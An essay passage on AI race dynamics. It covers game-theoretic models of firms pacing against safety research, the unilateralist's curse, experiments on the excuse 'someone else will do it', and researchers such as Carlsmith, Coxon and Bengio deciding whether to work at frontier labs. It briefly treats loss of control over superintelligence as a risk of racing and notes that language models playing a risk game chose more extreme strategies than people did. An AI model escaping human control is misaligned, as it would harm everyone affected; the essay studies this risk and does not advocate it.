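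The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those in front more likely to choose it again. The effect barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. In a separate analysis with its own baseline for each pair, the effects of imitation and falling behind both narrowly missed significance. Players also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game adopted more extreme strategies than people did.

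If the pattern of imitation is real, a careful company has some reason for hope, because its rival may copy its restraint as readily as its haste. But if falling behind also leads people to take risks, a careful company that pulls ahead may push its rival to take more of them, which would offset some of the benefit of its example.

### When selfish firms hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Their maximum speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower, constant speed, g. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits.

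When the danger is low, they race. When it is high enough, they stay level with safety research. In between, either outcome is stable, as in an assurance game. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety research, pacing is at least as profitable as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)·G

where h is roughly the yearly risk of disaster from racing and G is the rate at which racing would increase each firm's profits. If racing adds 20% a year to profits and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing pays at least as well as racing once the risk reaches about 10% a year. Even then, each firm may go on racing because it expects the other to, unless the risk is higher still. Selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves, but at these invented values they would accept a level of danger that most people would find appalling.

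*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player deploys its AI or waits. In this model, a disaster harms each player just as much whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares the two options. A company that thinks its rivals would cause the same disaster anyway is reasoning this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms hold back because doing so reduces the danger.

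Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do, so a team that learns it is behind can only take more risk. Companies that watch each other over time can instead slow down together and speed up again if someone cheats. The embedded evaluators Amodei wants are therefore more useful if the companies have also agreed on how to respond to what the evaluators find.

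### The most optimistic founder decides

Most of these models take the number of builders as given, but in reality it depends on who decides to become one. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem with such decisions that they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can do something alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, even if the others disagree.

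Suppose that founding another AI company would do more harm than good, and that N people are able to do it. Each of them judges the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^N

which is 41% for five people and 65% for ten. Nobody in this example is selfish or unusually foolish, since each of them would be right nine times out of ten.

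A founder needs money and staff, so he can't act entirely alone, but he can look for people who already agree with him and ignore everyone else. Altman, for example, took his idea to Musk, who already feared DeepMind. Potential founders' mistakes are also correlated, since many of them know each other and read the same arguments. The chance that at least one of them will make the mistake is therefore lower than the formula implies, but the chance that several will make it together is higher.

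The curse doesn't show that founding a company is wrong. If founding one is a good idea, having more potential founders makes it more likely that someone will do it. But a founder who knows that other well-informed people had the same opportunity and declined should take that as evidence against the idea.

One remedy is for potential founders to share their reasons before anyone acts. The biologists who examined mirror life did this, and most of them changed their minds. Sharing reasons is harder when the people with the most relevant knowledge are competitors. In 2015 DeepMind's founders could have explained better than anyone why a second laboratory would be dangerous, but they also stood to gain from not having a rival.

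Potential founders could instead discount their own optimism, assuming that whoever is most tempted to act is probably the most mistaken. For ten people to keep their combined chance of a mistake at 10%, each would have to limit theirs to about 1%. Such a strict standard would also prevent many good projects, and the least scrupulous people would ignore it.

Or they could defer to the group. If five people with the same 10% chance of error took a majority vote, they would approve a harmful company less than 1% of the time. But a majority can overrule someone who is right, as physicists probably would have done if they had voted on Szilárd's plan for secrecy in 1935.

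### Is AI a race at all?

Race models assume that getting there first is worth a great deal. Katja Grace, who argued that people hold technologies back more often than we think, doubts that this is true of advanced AI. She has compared advanced AI to the Trojan horse. A city has no reason to race its neighbour to bring the horse inside if the soldiers hidden in it will attack whoever lets them in.

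The 2023 Time essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race" describes a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully. But one of them considers sprinting, for the same reasons people give for building a technology they fear. Someone else might sprint, and he believes he could do it more carefully than the other man.

Talking about a race may help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that the language of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would raise e. If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5 came to think that a rival's success was as bad as a disaster, e would rise to 1 and the risk would rise from zero to 50%, a larger increase than adding a third team would cause.

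In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race, and that winning may be worth less than people think. Both points are objections to the usual case for racing, which describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) develops the argument. If the United States races China, it might lose. The race might also lead to war, for example if one country feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, or if they handed decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. And whoever won might lose control of the AI. Planners know the first two dangers from earlier arms races, but the third is new.

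The main reply is that a rival's lead could be a disaster even if nobody lost control of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that democracies had to reach superintelligence first because it would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he called the hope for a treaty on safety "fanciful". Rendall and colleagues accept that a country with superintelligence might dominate the others. Superintelligence that stayed under control would be well worth having, and a country might reasonably fear a rival that got it.

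The Trojan horse comparison works only if losing control is likely enough. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of losing control and a 50% chance that a hostile government would misuse a lead has good reason to race, but would not if those figures were reversed.

Which race people mean also matters. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The evidence for the race between companies is very strong, since their leaders have described it in emails, memos and public appeals to slow it down. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

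A country that races against China could create the rival it feared if China is not already racing, but a country that holds back could suffer badly if China is. American belief in the missile gap lasted several years, until officials got a better count of Soviet missiles. AI systems are much harder to count than missiles, so a false belief that China is racing might last much longer.

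## Motives, excuses and rewards

The belief that a rival is racing can be an honest mistake, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to build. In October 2016 British MPs proposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after allegations that it had used the weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, the Foreign Secretary, replied that other Western countries would soon fill the gap "with nothing like the same compunctions". His argument for selling weapons was the same one people use for building a technology they fear. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, the economists Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote his reply and think that such arguments may often be mere excuses.

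An argument is an excuse if the person giving it would have done the same thing without it. An excuse can still be sound, so exposing a founder's motives doesn't refute his reasoning. But motives matter more than usual here, because builders who claim to be more careful than their rivals are largely judging themselves.

Exley (2015), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, found a way to tell excuses from reasons. She had people weigh risky payments to themselves and risky payments to a charity. When the two did not conflict, people treated both kinds of risk alike. When they had to choose between them, they became less wary of their own risk and more wary of the charity's, which gave them grounds for keeping the money. Researchers later repeated the experiment and got the same main result.

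A similar test for a founder would be whether he accepts the argument "someone else will do it" when it works against him, such as when a rival uses it. Altman did not think Google should build AGI just because someone else would if it didn't.

### Mice and donations

In Falk and colleagues' main experiment, 252 people, mostly students, could take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without seeing each other's choices, and if one person took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Of these 128 people, 58.6% took the money, and all the groups' mice died.

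People took the money more often when they thought their choice was less likely to matter. Falk and colleagues used these answers to estimate that only 8.9% of the same people would have killed eight mice for €10 if each had decided alone.

They found much the same with donations to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation, 58.3% kept the money, and when they faced the choice again, 70.8% did. People who decided alone hardly changed the second time. In another version, people chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money too.

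Most of these people seem to have had a reason rather than an excuse. They were right that holding back would almost certainly have saved nothing. In the charity experiment, participants overestimated their influence, and observers with nothing at stake made similar estimates, so self-interest doesn't seem to have distorted the participants' beliefs. Yet by acting on the argument that holding back was useless, people made it true for everyone else in the group. About 18% of those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice refused the money anyway.

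An earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2016), describes an experiment that comes closer to a careful builder's position. Each of 110 people chose the chance that a mouse would die, from 0 to 100%, and received that percentage of €20. Nearly a third chose a chance between 0 and 100%. They took longer to decide than the others, and felt more remorse than those who had chosen certain death. In this group 30.9% spared the mouse outright, compared with 42.7% in a group that had to either kill it for €20 or spare it, though this difference could be due to chance. Falk and Szech think the middle options let people earn some money and still think well of themselves.

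Building a dangerous technology carefully is also a middle option, and it may attract people who would have stayed out if they could only have built it recklessly. That doesn't make it a bad option. A mouse with a 30% chance of dying is better off than one certain to die, but worse off than one whose owner refused the money.

### Norms and blame

The excuse that somebody else would do it anyway may have less power where people agree that an act is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir tested whether people act more selfishly when somebody else could take the same opportunity. In their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that people used the excuse when there was no social norm against the selfish act, but not when a norm condemned it. The version published under the same title in 2023 concludes only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear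 norm limits the excuse.

Other evidence is mixed. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) describes a market experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which people agreed that a norm condemned what they were doing and did it anyway. In Danzer and Holzmann's own survey of 2,414 Germans, people chose between cheap options and greener ones, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Their choices could earn them a bonus or fund a real cut in emissions. Some first read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. According to the preliminary results, reading this made them more likely to choose the polluting option, especially for travel and clothing, and they expected more people to do the same. The excuse may therefore weaken the norm against polluting choices.

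The biologists who studied mirror life quickly established a norm against creating it, but AI researchers have no settled norm against building AGI. If Bartling and Özdemir's first account is right, opponents of AGI could weaken the case for building it by persuading researchers that the work is shameful, even if they can't show that it is avoidable.

People also judge others by how easily someone else could have replaced them. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) described a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together, and varied how many others could have done each job. People held a worker less responsible for the ship when the worker had more potential replacements and when those replacements were more likely to be available. These experiments were about credit for a good result, so we can't be sure that blame works the same way.

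A founder who argues for building the technology says that it is coming anyway, so he is replaceable as far as the danger goes, but that nobody else would be so careful, so he is irreplaceable as far as safety goes. Both claims can be true, as they were for George the chemist, but they also give him as little blame and as much credit as possible. Wu and Gerstenberg cite earlier research in which people overestimated their own contributions to joint work.

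These results may not apply to founders. The experiments involved small sums and anonymous choices that took minutes, while founders deliberate for months and have to defend themselves in public. Deciding in a group raised the share of selfish choices by 13 to 19 percentage points, so most people would probably have chosen the same way alone. Careful builders also say they are doing less harm than whoever would otherwise build the technology, an option that participants in the group experiments didn't have. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people find "someone else will do it" persuasive enough to act on, but they can't show whether a particular founder is right.

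### Who is the careful one?

In 2017 the psychologists Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on a range of traits. Almost everyone overrated their own morality, and they overrated it more than their competence or sociability. In a 2014 study led by Constantine Sedikides, prisoners in England rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the public. The one exception was obeying the law, where they rated themselves about average.

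In a 2000 paper, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared such beliefs with behavior. Before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked said they would buy at least one flower, but the students expected only 56% of their peers to do so. 43% bought one, so the students had predicted other people's generosity much better than their own.

A founder could use that finding by predicting his own conduct as he would a stranger's. He would ask how a typical company behaves once it has investors and a close rival, and assume that his own will behave much the same unless he can identify a relevant difference. A legal structure he can't undo would be stronger evidence of a difference than his good intentions.

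Bengio writes that each American AI company claims to be the only one that would deploy powerful AI morally. If five companies each sincerely believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. An outsider who knew only this would give each company a one in five chance of being right, and so should a founder whose only evidence is his own conviction. Even if he isn't the most careful, he may do some good by being safer than whoever would otherwise have led. But if he overrates his own caution, he may enter a race he should have stayed out of.

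### What builders and opponents are paid

Builders are also much better rewarded than opponents. Sutskever's company, SSI, and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, can be compared because famous AI researchers founded them a year apart and neither had anything to sell. SSI raised $1 billion within three months. LawZero began with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025), and has since won far more from governments. But LawZero doesn't oppose building AI. Groups that campaign to stop AI altogether have no product to offer investors, and governments that want an AI industry are unlikely to fund them.

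The gap is even wider for the leading companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, September 2026) reported expected valuations of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic and more than $1 trillion for OpenAI. Many of their employees own shares, so they lose money if they leave early or the company slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he risked losing about $2 million in shares.

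Opponents can also depend on the builders' money. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that LawZero's donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Besides money, people who build AI get to work on some of the most interesting problems in science with colleagues they admire, and presidents ask to meet them. Opponents spend much of their time asking people to stop doing something, and if they succeed, nobody may know what they prevented.

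These rewards can shape the field without corrupting anyone. Suppose a hundred people think honestly about whether to build AGI, and fifty decide they should. Those fifty can raise billions of dollars and hire thousands of people, most of whom will agree with them. The other fifty go back to their old jobs or live on grants. Ten years later, most of the experts will think building was right, even if nobody has changed their mind.

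### The case for sincerity

Some cynics say that AI companies only pretend to be afraid. On this view, warning that AI could kill everyone makes a product sound powerful, distracts from the harm it does now, or persuades governments to shut out smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest prize with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn people about the danger. Of the three, only LeCun says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

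Alexander also shows that Amodei feared AI long before he could profit from saying so. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he wanted AI organisations to cooperate so that they would not neglect safety in an arms race. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

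Shane Legg also warned of the danger of AI in his thesis, before he helped start DeepMind. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

This is strong evidence against the theory that the fear is a sales pitch. But fearing AI and deciding to build it are separate judgements, and Alexander's evidence is almost entirely about the fear. Hinton and Bengio agree with Amodei that AI could be catastrophic, but neither decided to start a company to race at the frontier. The people who gave up shares to leave showed that they were sincere, but we can infer little from that about the motives of those who stayed.

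A sincere person can still reason badly about what to do. Bengio told Goldman that the companies' belief that they must stay at the frontier encourages them to see their work as inherently good. He called this "motivated cognition", in which people don't let themselves have thoughts that threaten their self-image. Someone who is truly afraid of AI may be especially prone to it, because he needs a better story than an indifferent person does to keep building. Falk and Tirole (2016) argue in *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning* that even a feeble story can protect a person's self-image if it suggests that his choice makes no difference.

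One sign of sincerity is support for rules that bind everyone. A person who builds only because others will should welcome a law that stops everyone. People don't always reason this way. In an experiment by Holzmann (2026), buyers of a polluting product who knew that another buyer could replace them were no more supportive of a carbon price than buyers who had no replacement. When the revenue would go into the general state budget, their support was five percentage points lower than that of the other buyers. By this standard, Amodei and the employees who asked for pacing did well, though they haven't yet faced a law that would require much sacrifice from them.

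### Joining and leaving

George's dilemma fits employees much better than founders like Altman or Amodei, because someone else will probably take any job an employee turns down.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy when he decided to join Anthropic to help shape the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the benefits don't currently justify the danger, so the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that someone else might do it anyway. He adds that people can easily misuse this argument when they really mean "I want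 to be part of the action".

He joined because he thinks working there might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can study dangerous behavior in the strongest models, set an example for others and support regulation, which he thinks outweighs what it adds to the race. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison also depends on what its staff would be doing instead. He is wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would be very expensive. But his decision to join didn't depend on judging Anthropic to be good overall, because he thinks some people could be right to work there even if it did more harm than good.

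Carlsmith also considers the argument that people should act as they would want everyone to act, which in a prisoner's dilemma would mean refusing to race. He rejects it here because some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever others do, so Anthropic's holding back would not mean that everyone held back.

He took several precautions against the pressures of the job. He published his views before he started, which makes it harder to change them without noticing, and agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, except about his work there. He wrote that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. When a reader urged him to refuse shares in the company, he acknowledged the conflict of interest but said he would accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly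 for his own security and freedom.

Jacob Coxon made the opposite choice in September 2026, after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed no rival would be as responsible. In remarks to Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

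Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon said. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger confirmed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon and these colleagues therefore disagreed more about what one person could do about the danger than about the danger itself.

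Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes his former colleagues' dilemma, which is that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they go on. Benton took a third option and joined METR, the independent testing organisation. He thinks governments won't restrain the companies while only insiders can see what they are building, so he wants to show that independent checks are possible. His experience may be scarcer at METR than at Anthropic, which would make him harder to replace.

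In October Bengio published a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and told those who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He began by admitting that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was far away and that others would find a solution in time. He wrote that he had believed "what I needed to believe" to go on with work he loved. ChatGPT made that impossible, and he began to fear for his children and grandchildren.

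Bengio blames his love of the work, which resembles the curiosity that kept some of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos. He may also have had a financial motive for part of that time, since he co-founded the company Element AI in 2016. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, because they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it can conflict with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model.

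He has an interest in the answer too. He writes in his letter that LawZero needs people, and some of those who leave might work for him. He told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his research at LawZero. He may be right about his method, but he again has a reason to believe something that lets him continue his work.

The letter's main weakness is that it asks the most cautious people to leave. If only they go, the companies may become more reckless, as George's older friend feared the weapons laboratory would. The effect also depends on each person's job. Coxon studied how to train models, so his departure may have slowed Anthropic slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its caution, and the move helps only if the researcher can do more good elsewhere. Bengio's advice would therefore make more sense for people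 who improve the models' capabilities, especially if so many left together that the companies could not quickly replace them.
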